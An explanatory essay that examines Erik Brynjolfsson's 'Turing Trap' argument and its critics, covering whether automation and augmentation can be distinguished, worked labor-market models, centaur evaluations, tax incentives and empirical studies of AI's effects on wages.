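# Criticisms of Erik Brynjolfsson's "Turing Trap" and of the line between automation and augmentation

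## What "The Turing Trap" argues

Erik Brynjolfsson's *The Turing Trap*, published in the spring 2022 issue of *Daedalus*, is an essay about how artificial intelligence affects the distribution of income and power. The title refers to the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, under which a machine counts as intelligent if nobody can tell its answers from a person's. Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford University, thinks the test has given researchers and companies a poor target, because a machine that imitates people closely can replace them, and people whom an employer can replace have little bargaining power. He would prefer more machines that let people do what they could not do before.

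The argument has several steps, and a reader can accept some of them and reject others.

### The terms

Brynjolfsson uses "human-like AI" to mean AI that matches what people already do. He avoids the more common phrase "human-level AI" because it implies that intelligence lies on a single scale, perhaps with people at the top. A 1970s pocket calculator doesn't fit on such a scale, because it multiplies better than anyone but is useless at nearly everything else.

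Automation means that a machine performs a task that a person used to perform. Augmentation means that a machine lets a person do something they could not do before, or makes their work more valuable. Both terms describe what happens to tasks, while economists use "substitute" and "complement" to describe what happens in the labor market. A machine is a substitute for labor if its spread lowers the demand for that labor, and a complement if its spread raises that demand. Brynjolfsson's example of a complement is the bulldozer, because an entrepreneur will pay far more for a worker with a bulldozer than for one with a shovel.

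Brynjolfsson's argument depends on automation producing substitutes for human labor and augmentation producing complements to it. He writes as though this followed from the definitions, but it is a claim about labor markets. It could be false of a particular machine even when everyone agrees on what the machine does.

### From imitation to the trap

Brynjolfsson's argument starts with employers. He writes that executives who have machines that replicate human abilities at a task "can and often will replace humans in those tasks." Researchers can test this by checking whether firms that adopt such systems later hire fewer people for the same work.

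In a competitive market, wages depend on the marginal product of labor, which is the output added by one more hour of human work. If a machine can supply that hour cheaply, the person's hour adds little, and more of the gains go to the machine's owners and inventors. Total output still rises. Brynjolfsson says that automation and augmentation both increase labor productivity (output per hour worked) and with it average income, but he warns that no economic law guarantees everyone a share.

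As evidence that technology can benefit workers, Brynjolfsson cites the more than tenfold growth in median wages since 1820, which he credits mainly to technology that amplified workers. The jet engine, for example, made pilots so productive that cheaper flights raised the number of pilots. As evidence that technology can harm workers, he cites labor's falling share of income and a forty-year fall in average real wages for Americans with only a high school education. He names changes in the use of technology as the biggest single cause, ahead of trade. This evidence concerns the software and machinery of earlier decades, and AI may not have the same effects. Brynjolfsson himself warns against relying on a reassuring past to predict the future.

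Lower pay leads to a loss of bargaining power, meaning what workers can obtain because production suffers if they leave. Brynjolfsson draws on the theory of incomplete contracts, which Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed in the 1980s and 1990. No contract can cover every situation, so employers and workers keep renegotiating. Each time, whoever controls an asset essential to the business does better, and for most workers that asset is their knowledge.

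Nobody else can absorb everything a person knows, and the law provides no way to transfer ownership of that knowledge, which protects the person who has it. No one person can know enough to run even a medium-sized business, so firms have had to spread knowledge, and some power with it, over many people. But once knowledge is codified as data or a trained model, a company can own it, copy it, sell it and gather it in one place.

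An example with invented numbers shows how this affects a negotiation. Suppose a workshop earns $100 an hour with its one experienced technician and $40 without. Losing the technician would cost the owner $60 an hour, so the technician can hold out for up to that much. Now the owner buys software that reproduces most of what the technician knows, and the workshop can earn $95 an hour without the technician, after paying for the software. The technician can now hold out for at most $5, despite being as skilled as before. Brynjolfsson says only that codifying knowledge "enables (though does not demand)" a greater concentration of power.

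Brynjolfsson also argues that concentrated wealth tends to bring concentrated political power. He quotes a line attributed to the Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis, that a country can have democracy or great concentrations of wealth but not both. In Brookings' *The Turing Trap* (2022), a public conversation with the economist Anton Korinek that November, he conceded that the line "may be a little extreme" but maintained that the tendency exists.

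Brynjolfsson grants that a fully automated economy could in principle share its output with everyone. The final step of his argument is that people no longer needed for production would have no way to stop a later change that left them with little or nothing. They could not strike and, as he told Korinek, would live at the mercy of other people's benevolence. He calls this equilibrium, in which those without power cannot improve their position, the Turing Trap. On this reasoning, a generous basic income would not free anyone from the trap, because whoever grants it can take it away.

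Brynjolfsson's main historical evidence for the last step is free trade. Economists recommended it on the understanding that governments would compensate the workers it hurt, but the winners gained power and dropped the compensation. The case supports the claim that winners break their promises fairly well. It is weaker evidence that losers stay powerless, since by his own account those workers' anger helped bring about the tariffs that followed.

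In the Brookings conversation, Brynjolfsson also limited the remedy to the next few decades, during which he expected people to remain indispensable to production. After that, he said, societies would need institutions that give people political and bargaining power even though production no longer depends on them. He called this "very tricky" but did not expect it to be the pressing problem even in 2030.

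### The separate claim about value

The argument so far concerns how income is divided. Brynjolfsson also claims that augmentation creates more value than automation does, and so leaves more income to divide.

He illustrates it with a diagram of three nested regions. The smallest holds the human tasks that machines could automate, the next holds everything that people can do, and the outermost, which is much larger, adds new tasks that people could do with the help of machines. The relative sizes are not based on measurements. He supports the argument with economic history, where most of the value created since ancient times comes from new goods and services rather than cheaper versions of old ones. In his thought experiment, ancient Greece automates the making of its clay pots but never develops new products. He adds that 60 percent of people now work in occupations that did not exist in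 1940.

Brynjolfsson's modern example is the bookstore. Jeff Bezos could have replaced the cashiers in existing bookstores with robots, which would have trimmed costs and changed little else. Amazon instead rebuilt the business around a far larger selection, customer ratings and reviews, and ordering from home at any hour. The example supports well the claim that redesign creates more value than replacement, but the benefits it describes go to customers and Amazon. Brynjolfsson does not use it to show that people who sell books came out ahead, so the claim about value could be true even if the claim about wages were false.

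He also argues that automation is harder than it looks, because a job consists of many tasks and some of them are hard for machines. An AI system may read mammograms better than a radiologist, but a radiologist has twenty-six other tasks, such as comforting a worried patient. In a study published in 2018, Brynjolfsson, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock examined 950 occupations and found none in which the machine learning of the time could do every task.

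### Why automation wins anyway

Brynjolfsson argues that markets lead profit-seeking firms to automate even when augmentation would be worth more, and that technologists, managers and policy-makers each have their own reasons to favor automation.

The market failure is an externality, a cost that falls on someone outside the transaction. When a firm replaces a worker, it counts the wages it saves but not the effects on the worker's family and town, where lost work can bring alcoholism, crime and opioid abuse. The standard theorem that markets produce efficient outcomes does not hold when such costs exist or when innovation changes what an economy can produce, and AI involves both.

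Technologists like imitating people because it supplies ready-made problems. A professor has trouble inventing a project for a graduate student that is new, useful and achievable. Copying something people already do solves most of that problem, since they have shown that the task is possible. Brynjolfsson thinks this often steers researchers toward tasks that are harder for machines. Picking a ripe blueberry is easy for a person and very hard for a machine, while scanning billions of web pages is the reverse.

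Managers have simpler motives for automating, since labor is the largest cost in almost every company's budget. Replacing a worker with a machine in an existing task requires no redesign of the business, and the manager can compare the result with the old way of working. A company can also cut costs on its own, but it needs customers to create a new market. Many investors favor "scalable" businesses, which often means businesses that can grow without hiring.

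The issue for policy-makers is tax. Congress equalized the top federal rates on labor and capital income in 1986 but has since let them diverge. In 2021 the top rate was 37 percent on labor income and 20 percent on long-term capital gains. The 37 percent rate still applies in 2026, according to the Tax Foundation. Investors also pay no tax on a gain until they sell, and if they die first, their heirs inherit the asset with the taxable gain reset to zero.

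Brynjolfsson illustrates the point with two imaginary firms that each use AI to earn $1 billion in profit. The first employs a thousand people, whose work the AI augments. It owes corporate and payroll taxes, and its employees owe income and payroll taxes. The second employs nobody and may owe only the same corporate tax. This difference doesn't by itself show that the tax code favors automation. The first firm generates a thousand salaries on top of its profit, and even a neutral tax code would collect more from the larger total income. A lower tax rate on each dollar spent on machines than on each dollar spent on workers would push a manager toward automation.

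Data on effective tax rates support the argument better than the comparison of the two firms does. Brynjolfsson cites a study by Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo for his claim about these rates. Sara Brown reports in an MIT Sloan summary of their research that labor has faced an average tax rate of about 25 percent over the last few decades, while the average rate on capital such as equipment and software fell to 5 percent in the 2000s and 2010s. Brookings' *Does the U.S. Tax Code Favor Automation*, a summary of the study itself, gives a higher figure for labor, above 28.5 percent. It attributes part of the gap to bonus depreciation, which lets a business write off much of an investment immediately instead of over the equipment's useful life.

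### What Brynjolfsson asks for

He first asks researchers to replace the Turing test, and the thinking behind it, with practical benchmarks that reward systems for exceeding what people could do alone. He returned to this in *Position: AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, where Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) proposed "centaur evaluations," in which a person and an AI system solve a task jointly, because most existing tests leave people out. Progress looks slow. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab lists its centaur evaluations as still in preparation, and Kulveit, Leech and colleagues write in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* that the field's dominant tests still measure how well AI performs by itself.

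Brynjolfsson wants the tax system to treat labor and capital equally, and he sees a case for going further and favoring wages, for instance through a larger earned income tax credit, which supplements the pay of low earners. He prefers broad incentives to a list of approved technologies, partly because he concedes that most technologies both augment and replace workers. His model is a carbon tax, which makes pollution more expensive and lets each business decide how to respond.

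Brynjolfsson's third request is that governments provide or subsidize training. Companies may need to spend nine dollars on intangible human capital for every dollar they spend on machine learning. But a company that trains a worker may lose that worker to a competitor, and workers often lack the cash or credit to pay for training themselves.

Brynjolfsson objects to the balance between automation and augmentation, not to automation itself. He told Korinek that he would love technology to go faster, and that skills and institutions should catch up. When a member of the Brookings audience asked whether people should then never have invented the tractor, he answered that he was very happy to have tractors and would welcome much more automation of dirty, dangerous and unpleasant work.

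### Where the critics aim

Brynjolfsson thanks the economist Avi Goldfarb for comments on the essay, though Goldfarb became one of its leading critics. He also thanks seminar participants at the University of Toronto's Creative Destruction Lab, which advises startups. Goldfarb is the lab's chief data scientist, and Joshua Gans is its chief economist. In June 2023, Goldfarb and Gans wrote a reply with Ajay Agrawal that included a formal model.

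In *The Turing Transformation*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) challenge three parts of the argument. They doubt that anyone can reliably sort technologies into those that automate and those that augment. They deny that automating a task must hurt workers as a group. A machine that takes over a scarce skill eliminates the skill premium, the extra pay the skill earned, but it may also open the work to many people who never had the skill. They also dispute that human-like AI is to blame for inequality, since computers and the internet did things no person could do and still favored people who were already well paid.

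## Whether automation and augmentation can be told apart

Brynjolfsson wants researchers, managers and governments to shift some of their effort from automation to augmentation. To do that, they must be able to tell the two apart. But Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb remark that the same technology can automate one person's work and augment another's. Other writers add that the label can change as a technology develops, and that some progress fits neither category.

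### The tractor and the warehouse

In the Brookings conversation, Brynjolfsson was asked about tractors, which took over work that people did by hand. He pointed out that someone still had to drive them, "at least for a while," and that this created demand for drivers. He conceded that drawing a sharp line between automation and augmentation is tricky, because the answer depends on which level of the system one looks at. The same machine can replace labor at one level and complement it at another.

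Suppose ten people can prepare one field in a day, and one person with a tractor can do the same. The tractor complements the driver, who can now prepare ten times as much land in an hour, and substitutes for the other nine people. With the same kind of tractor, the farm will employ one person if it still needs only one field a day, or twenty if cheaper plowing leads it to cultivate twenty fields a day.

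Brynjolfsson offers Amazon's reinvention of the bookstore as a model of augmentation. Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, finds it unclear whether the machines in Amazon's warehouses augment the workers or the workers augment the machines. He compares the case with nineteenth-century knitting frames. A frame still needed an operator, who could produce far more cloth than any craftsman, but calling that operator augmented overlooks the several workers who lost their livelihoods. Gonçalves also asks how anyone can know that the skills machines leave to people won't soon become obsolete. He calls the distinction "conceptually vague, empirically undertested" and would rather discuss who controls the technology.

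Gonçalves makes these remarks in a few sentences of a defense of Turing and offers no data on warehouses. His question still exposes a gap in the definition of augmentation, which covers both enabling people to do new things and making their work more valuable. Software that directs a warehouse worker from shelf to shelf may let that worker handle many more orders an hour. If it also lets a newcomer learn the job in a day, the worker has little bargaining power, so whether the software counts as augmentation depends on whether the measure is output or bargaining power.

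Part of Brynjolfsson's argument survives this objection, because one can still ask whether a particular machine raises or lowers demand for a particular group's labor. But the answer depends on the market as well as the machine, so an engineer who looks only at the design cannot follow the advice to build AI that augments workers.

### A label that changes over time

Korinek raised a harder problem in the same conversation. Many production processes require several steps. When machines take over some of them, the remaining steps become more valuable, so the technology augments the people who do them, until machines take over the last step and no human work is left in the process.

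An invented example shows how suddenly automation can go from raising the value of a worker's time to nearly eliminating it. A product sells for $100 and requires four steps, each taking an hour of human work, so an hour brings in $25. If a machine takes over one step at negligible cost, each remaining hour brings in about $33. This rises to $50 when people do two steps and $100 when they do only one. (The example holds the price fixed, although competition would probably lower it.) Once a machine takes over the last step too, an employer has no reason to pay a person more than the machine costs to run, which is almost nothing.

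Each of the first three machines would count as augmentation when it arrived. Korinek suggested that progress within a sector naturally augments labor at first and automates it later. He added that because the human brain's abilities are finite, the Turing Trap may be unavoidable in the long run unless progress stops.

Brynjolfsson accepted the reasoning about steps and asked whether another part of the chain then becomes valuable. The list of steps is fixed in Korinek's argument, but Brynjolfsson believes that machines keep creating new tasks for people. However, new tasks protect workers only if people can do them better or more cheaply than machines can, and a machine that can do every old task may well be able to do the new ones too.

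Mechanize, a company whose business is automation, published a stronger version of the argument. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that the choice between tools that assist people and agents that replace them is a false one. They expect AI to augment people in the short run, because its abilities are still limited, and to replace them in the long run, because full replacement is more competitive. In their example, a person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room to clean it, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody present.

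To support their view that nobody can steer technology elsewhere, they cite inventions that several people made independently. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult, for instance, discovered the same process for smelting aluminum in 1886, on opposite sides of the Atlantic. They also argue that governments can restrict a technology only when it has good substitutes or its benefits come slowly. Nuclear weapons, unlike nuclear power, had no substitutes, so many countries built them despite international efforts to limit them.

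Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replies that societies do leave useful technologies unused. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport. His main example is renewable energy, which became competitive with fossil fuels because governments and investors supported it while it was unprofitable. He thinks AI that assists people could become cheaper in the same way, as it gains customers. But ordinary people can buy such tools only while they have money to spend, so he thinks automation could destroy the market for them if it comes first.

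Both sides have a commercial interest in the answer. The Mechanize essay ends with an invitation to software engineers to apply for jobs, and Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI models that serve individual users. Neither essay names Brynjolfsson, but they disagree about whether the direction of technology is a choice, as he insists it is.

Drago's examples are good evidence against a fixed order of invention, but weaker evidence against Korinek's argument. Solar panels and coal plants supply the same electricity, so solar power could displace coal once it became cheap enough. But using a system that needs a person also means paying that person's wage, however cheap the software becomes. Drago defines augmentative AI as systems that help people complete a task without replacing them entirely, and the first three machines in the four-step example would fit that definition.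 The Mechanize essay's cleaning example shows that robots can multiply faster than cleaners, but not that a robot will cost less than a person with a vacuum cleaner.

### Progress that fits neither label

Even for one group of workers at one moment, two categories may be too few. Ide and Talamàs (2026), in *The Turing Valley*, model a firm in which AI tries each problem first and refers its failures to people. A problem requires two kinds of knowledge. AI has more of one kind than people do and less of the other, and the only way to find out who can solve a problem is to try it. Every attempt takes the same amount of time. Computing power is plentiful, so human time is the bottleneck, and competition passes the gains from cooperation on to workers. Under these assumptions a worker's hourly wage, measured in solved problems, is:

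wage = AI's failures that people solve ÷ all of AI's failures

Suppose AI fails on 50 of 100 problems, and people spend an hour on each of those 50 and solve 20. An hour of human work then yields 0.40 solutions. People would accept this arrangement only if they would solve less than 40% of the fresh problems they could work on instead. Now suppose AI gains some of the knowledge it lacked and learns to solve 5 of the 20 problems that people were solving, plus another 20 that nobody could solve. It refers only 25 problems to people, who solve 15 of them, so the yield rises to 0.60. The firm needs people for fewer problems but pays them 50% more per hour.

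The wage can also fall. If AI learns to solve 5 of the problems people were solving and only 5 that nobody could solve, it refers 40 problems to people, who solve 15, and the yield drops to 0.375. In general, the wage rises when AI learns to solve a larger share of the unsolved problems than of the problems people were solving.

When AI takes over 5 problems from people, that is automation in the usual sense. In this model, augmentation means that a previously unsolvable problem becomes solvable with a person's help. The 20 unsolved problems that AI learns to handle alone fit neither category, because no person solved them before and none has to help afterward. The wage rises because people stop wasting hours on those problems.

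This gain disappears if people and AI can fully combine what they know. When AI fails at a problem, a person could then supply one kind of knowledge while AI supplied the other. Together they could already solve every problem that AI later learns to solve alone by improving its weaker kind of knowledge. Suppose that combining knowledge solves 24 of the 30 problems that neither could solve separately, including the 20 that AI is about to learn. The team then solves 44 of the 50 problems it attempts, so an hour of human work yields 0.88 solutions. When AI learns the same 25 problems as before, 25 remain, of which the team solves 19, and the yield falls to 0.76. Workers still earn more than they would without combining knowledge, but AI's progress now lowers their wage because AI takes over only problems that the team could already solve.

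The model does not show how often each case occurs, which is an empirical question. Ide and Talamàs quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who said in 2026 that AI tools either succeed or fail and have been very bad at partial progress. If so, it would be hard to combine the tools' knowledge with a person's. The model also assumes that computing power is plentiful. If it were scarcer than human time, machine owners would collect the gains from cooperation.

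The model partly supports Brynjolfsson. In the model, improving AI where it already surpasses people, as he recommends, always raises the wage. But making AI better at what people do best, a goal he distrusts, can also raise it.

### Six factors and a tax

Before his critics wrote, Brynjolfsson conceded in his essay that officials are unlikely to be able to define in advance which technologies augment people. He added in a note that the distinction between complements and substitutes is clear in theory but "can be trickier in practice." When Korinek asked him how to sort technologies, he answered with six factors from an article he wrote with Tom Mitchell.

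The six factors are how far the technology substitutes for labor, how far it complements labor, how much more customers buy when the price falls, how their purchases change as they grow richer, how the supply of labor responds to wages, and how businesses redesign their processes. The response to price matters because, on the imaginary farm, a tractor that makes each worker ten times as productive raises employment only if the farm cultivates more than ten times as much land.

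Brynjolfsson said these factors are "to some extent choice variables" and concluded that people can design technologies that tend to raise wages. The factors support a weaker conclusion, because engineers can decide which tasks a machine performs but not how much more food customers will buy when it gets cheaper. The same system could raise employment in one industry and lower it in another.

He hopes that broad tax incentives can avoid the need to sort technologies. He told Korinek that managers would make slightly more money each time they made a slightly more augmenting decision, and nobody in government would have to approve it. He also mentioned a value-added tax as a way to treat labor and capital more evenly.

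The comparison with a carbon tax is weak in one respect, because governments can measure how much carbon a fuel contains but have no such measure of augmentation. They can instead observe wages and spending on equipment. Suppose one builder employs ten people with shovels at $20 an hour each, while another employs one bulldozer driver at $40 an hour. A subsidy of 10 percent of wages pays the first builder $20 an hour and the second $4. The subsidy therefore favors the builder without the bulldozer, even though Brynjolfsson uses the bulldozer as an example of a machine that augments workers.

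A tax can favor employment without anyone having to identify augmentation, but favoring employment does not ensure augmentation. It does little to support Brynjolfsson's claim that augmentation creates more value, and it may not give workers much more bargaining power. A worker kept on only because of a subsidy depends on whoever grants it, much as the recipient of a basic income does. Taxing labor and capital equally is easier to defend, because it removes a tax incentive to replace people and does not pay employers to avoid useful machines.

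### Measuring what a person adds

Brynjolfsson has also tried to make augmentation measurable. He told Korinek in 2022 that technologists are extremely good at hitting targets but lack targets for augmentation, and that he hoped to publish some within about a year. Haupt and Brynjolfsson released their proposal for centaur evaluations in July 2025.

In the design that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab describes, the organizers specify who takes part, what the person and the AI system can see and do, and how to score the result. For an AI model *i*, they write the team's performance as:

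Y = fᵢ(K, L)

Here K is the computing budget, which they can count in tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), and L is the number of minutes of human time. They compare the team's score with two baselines, the person alone, fᵢ(0, L), and the AI alone, fᵢ(K, 0). They can also estimate how much one more minute of human time adds to the score, the counterpart of the marginal product of labor.

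Suppose a person scores 50 alone, the AI scores 70 alone, and together they score 80. The AI has raised the person's score by 30 points, which looks like strong augmentation. But an employer who already has the AI gains only 10 points by adding the person, and the person's bargaining power rests on those 10 points. A centaur evaluation includes both numbers, so it can show when a tool that helps a worker also makes that worker easier to do without.

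Even the contribution of 10 points can mislead, because people can add less to the score while producing more per hour. In the example based on *The Turing Valley*, people add 20 solutions per 100 problems before AI improves and 15 afterward, but their hourly yield rises from 0.40 to 0.60. Ide and Talamàs show that the gap between the team and the AI alone equals the marginal product of labor when both work on every problem together. When AI goes first, the marginal product is that gap divided by the AI's failure rate, or 0.15 ÷ 0.25 = 0.60 after the improvement. If the score is the share of problems solved, the failure rate is one minus the AI's score when it works alone.

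Early results suggest that the ability to automate and the ability to assist are at least partly separate. *CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) ranked AI models on both abilities and found only a modest correlation. The model best at automating lost to another model at assisting on five of seven tasks. The unaided worker outranked every assisted one on three tasks, so assistance did not reliably help. These results partly answer Gonçalves's complaint that the distinction is undertested, but they do not show how a firm that buys the better assistant will change its hiring or pay.

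Such tests cost more than automated ones because someone must recruit and observe the participants. In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) propose ordinary benchmarks for basic screening, simulated users for quick trials, and real people mainly for systems close to deployment. They warn that simulated users probably underrepresent the fatigue, bias and variety of real people. A benchmark that relied only on simulated users could therefore misjudge how much a system helps a worker.

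### How long people stay indispensable

Korinek's argument from stages is less urgent if the last stage is far away. Brynjolfsson expected that it was, and said that people would remain indispensable for "a few decades." He mentioned that Greg Brockman of OpenAI had suggested 2029 as the year when machines could do most of what people do, but his own guess was somewhat later. He saw plenty of work that only people could do at the time, including childcare, elder care, cleaning the environment, innovation, the arts, teaching and deliveries.

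Four years later, some items on that list hold up better than others. AI systems now write most of the code at the leading AI companies and have solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, so innovation now belongs on the list only with qualification. People also use AI for more than routine execution. In *CentaurEval* (2025), a coding benchmark that measures the value of collaboration, 12 of the 15 best performers reported relying on AI for high-level strategy. Much of the physical and personal work on the list still needs people.

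Kulveit and colleagues cite an Anthropic index that classed 52 percent of tasks as augmenting in 2026, up from 47 percent in 2025. The rise seems to favor Brynjolfsson's longer horizon, but it is also compatible with Korinek's argument that people remain useful until machines can do the last step. The index measures only how people use AI, not how demand for their labor changes, and users choose tasks that suit the system.

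For work done on a computer, it is therefore no longer safe to plan on "a few decades". Brynjolfsson's remedy of keeping people involved in production may have less time to work than he expected, and the institutions he wanted for the period after that become more urgent.

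## Whether automating tasks makes workers worse off

As long as production still needs people, automation affects them mainly through their pay. Brynjolfsson expects it to push wages down. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb argue that the effect depends on whose skill the machine takes over, since automating a rare one may let many more people do the rest of the job. They made a related argument in *Science* in 2023, under the title *Do we want less automation?*

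### A model with one rare skill

Their model adapts one by Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shares many of Brynjolfsson's worries. A firm's product requires two tasks, and its output equals the smaller of the two amounts:

Y = min(y₁, y₂)

Production requires two tasks, and more of one is worthless without more of the other. Anyone can do the second task, but only a few people can do the first one well. The rest are so bad at it that no firm would hire them to do both. Everyone can also earn a low hourly wage working for themselves.

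Suppose, for illustration, that there are three workers, one of whom has the rare skill. Each has two hours to work, can complete one unit of a task per hour, and could earn 0.20 an hour in self-employment. Unless one worker handles both tasks, the firm loses 40 percent of its output to poor coordination. An AI system can do the skilled task for 0.25 per unit.

Before AI, the firm hires only the skilled worker, who spends an hour on each task and produces one unit. Adding an unskilled partner would double the hours but raise output to only 1.2 units, which isn't worth the extra pay. The skilled worker earns at least 0.40, which self-employment would pay, and at most 1.00, the full value of the product. The other two workers are self-employed and earn 0.40 each.

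With AI, no worker needs the rare skill. Any of the three can spend both hours on the common task, which yields 1.2 units after the 40 percent loss. The AI supplies the same amount of the skilled task for 0.30, which leaves 0.90. If firms compete for workers, each worker earns the full 0.90.

| Earnings | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled worker | 0.40 to 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Each of the other two | 0.40 | 0.90 |
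| All three together | 1.20 to 1.80 | 2.70 |

The skilled worker loses at most 0.10 and may gain, while the other workers more than double their earnings. In this Turing Transformation, a machine built to replace a person has raised total labor income and reduced inequality without creating any new tasks for people.

The result changes if the skilled worker is the only worker. The worker produces 1.00 without AI, and production with AI would yield only 0.90, so the firm has no reason to adopt AI if the worker accepts a low enough wage. But the firm can threaten to adopt it. If it could run the AI with someone who accepts 0.40, it would keep 0.50, so it will reject any wage that leaves it with less. The most the skilled worker can demand therefore falls from 1.00 to 0.50.

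Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb apply the term "Turing Trap" to the case where wages would fall if the firm adopted AI, and they discuss the threat separately. The threat is closer to what Brynjolfsson fears, because the worker is as productive as before and has lost only bargaining power. The figure of 0.50 depends on the firm being able to find someone for 0.40, and the model leaves out how the two sides would bargain.

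The favorable result also depends on workers staying scarce. In the example, output rises from 1 unit to 3.6, and the firm sells every unit at the old price. If customers want only 1.2 units, the firm needs one worker and has three candidates, whose competition pushes the wage down to 0.40. The skilled worker may then lose as much as 0.60, and nobody else's wage rises.

The AI must also be unable to do the common task. If it learns to do that task too, the firm needs none of the three, as in Korinek's argument about the last step of a production process. The AI's owner must also not charge so much that little is left for wages.

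### Taxi drivers and call-center agents

Since 1865, London taxi drivers have had to pass an exam on the city's streets, which takes most of them three or four years of study. Phones now give anyone the same directions for free. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb accept that taxi drivers' wages have fallen as a result, as Brynjolfsson would expect. But digital maps and ride-hailing apps together also opened the work to almost anyone with a car. They note that the United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and that more than ten times as many people were driving for Uber alone by 2023.

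These figures show that many people entered the trade, but not whether they were better off. A count of drivers doesn't distinguish someone who drives two evenings a week from someone who drives full time, and it leaves out earnings. Driving, the task still left to people, may also be automated. In Justified Posteriors' *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines*, a podcast interview, Goldfarb said that self-driving cars had taken longer than he expected but now seemed imminent.

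When Charter, a publication about work, asked Gans whether AI might reduce inequality by pushing everyone into low-wage work, he conceded that technology had eliminated the taxi drivers' premium but thought most jobs were different. An immigrant gardener who struggles to write emails in English can win more clients if AI writes the emails. Native-speaking gardeners may earn somewhat less, but many others earn more.

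The gardener is a stronger example than the driver because gardening is a skill that not everyone has, so the gardener can still charge for it once AI handles the emails. Most adults can drive, which is the skill the driver is left with once AI handles navigation.

Both sides also cite evidence from the same call center. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a company that gave an AI assistant to some of its customer-support agents before others, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those who didn't yet. The customers had software problems, and a typical conversation took more than half an hour. The assistant suggested replies that agents could use or ignore.

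The study circulated as a working paper in 2023 and appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025. Two reviews of AI research, *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023) and *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), describe the early version. That version covered 5,179 agents and found that the assistant raised the number of issues they resolved per hour by about 14 percent. Newer and less skilled agents gained the most, and the best agents gained little.

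Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb call this automation because the assistant finds the answer to the customer's problem, which skilled agents could already do. Less skilled agents can then succeed by explaining the answer politely, which more people are able to do. Brynjolfsson calls it augmentation in *Navigating the Future of Work* (2024), an American Enterprise Institute collection of essays by him, Adam Thierer and Acemoglu. He emphasizes that a person still talks to the customer and remains in charge. They agree about what happened, but Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb are classifying the task, while Brynjolfsson is classifying the job.

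Brynjolfsson adds that such tools distribute income more equally. The study's main results concern productivity, however, and a smaller gap in output narrows the gap in pay only if pay rises with output. The study also gives some support to his older worry, because it suggests that the assistant spreads the best agents' methods to everyone else. Those agents gain little from the assistant, while the company gets a copy of what they know and needs them less.

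Other call centers may see different results. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, found that AI improved the conversations but not how well agents resolved the underlying problems. The AI also disrupted the work of the top performers.

### Rare skills, common skills and pay

Autor and Thompson (2025) run a much broader test in *Expertise*, covering four decades of computerization. They start from the fact that a job combines several tasks, and that a worker must be able to do all the ones machines don't. If a machine takes over the hardest tasks, more people qualify for the job, so employment rises and pay falls. If it takes over the easy tasks, fewer people qualify for what remains, so employment falls and pay rises.

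To test this, they compared official descriptions of job tasks from 1977 and 2018. They rated a task as requiring more expertise if its description used words that are rare in ordinary writing and belong to a particular field. They then compared the changes in tasks with changes in pay and employment across 303 US occupations between 1980 and 2018. As predicted, pay and employment moved in opposite directions.

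Accounting clerks and inventory clerks, who both lost routine work to computers, illustrate the pattern. Accounting clerks lost simple bookkeeping and kept the harder problem-solving. Their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their typical hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from about $13 to $18. Inventory clerks lost their more expert tasks, such as checking stock against records, and kept the counting and stocking. Their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, while their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

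This is good evidence that the effect of automation depends on which skill it replaces. It also shows that whether workers are worse off depends on the comparison. Experienced inventory clerks saw the occupation's pay fall by 13 percent, but newcomers may have earned more than in any other job available to them. If hours per worker did not change, the total pay of inventory clerks more than doubled, which fits the Turing Transformation. The gain to workers as a group depends on what the newcomers would have earned elsewhere, which the figures do not show.

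Occupations that lost more tasks than they gained tended to shrink, whatever the level of expertise. So automating an expert task can reduce the work in an occupation even as it makes more people eligible for it. Autor and Thompson also assume that customers buy a lot more when a product gets cheaper, but they acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen because customers did not need much more accounting.

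### Free clay pots

Brynjolfsson agrees that automation can make workers richer by lowering the prices of the goods they buy, but he argues that this gain is limited. He writes in a 2024 essay that merely imitating people "sets a ceiling on progress." In *The Turing Trap*, he imagines machines taking over every job in ancient Greece, from herding sheep to burning incense for the sick. The Greeks would enjoy a life of leisure, but their health and living standards would fall far short of modern ones, since even an unlimited supply of free clay pots has limited value.

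Goldfarb accepts a similar point about individual goods. In the Justified Posteriors interview, he said that if robots made medicine very cheap, medicine would make up a smaller share of the economy, as happened with farming. Growth would then depend on whatever machines still could not do cheaply. He added that consumers could still benefit enormously from better health, and that economic statistics may not fully capture this benefit.

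The ceiling exists only if the list of goods stays fixed. The list stays fixed in the thought experiment because the machines copy work that Greeks were already doing, and nobody uses the new leisure to invent anything. Real automation has sometimes freed people to invent things. Thierer gives the example of the human "calculators" who did arithmetic for companies and government agencies. He writes that after mainframe computers displaced them, they became the programmers behind the digital revolution.

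Invention is also a human task that machines can automate. In 2026, AI systems proved mathematical results that people had sought for decades. That November, OpenAI reported that its general-purpose models, with some help from specialized ones, had designed new proteins that showed signs of binding to their targets in laboratory tests. These theorems and proteins are not yet products, and a drug still needs years of trials. But an AI that does a scientist's work can lead to new kinds of goods, even though it is as human-like as one that makes pots.

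Brynjolfsson could call such systems augmentation, since he writes that tools for invention will speed up the growth of human abilities. That label fits when a scientist uses the tool, but less well when the system does the research largely by itself. In that case, automation could also provide much of the extra value he attributes to augmentation.

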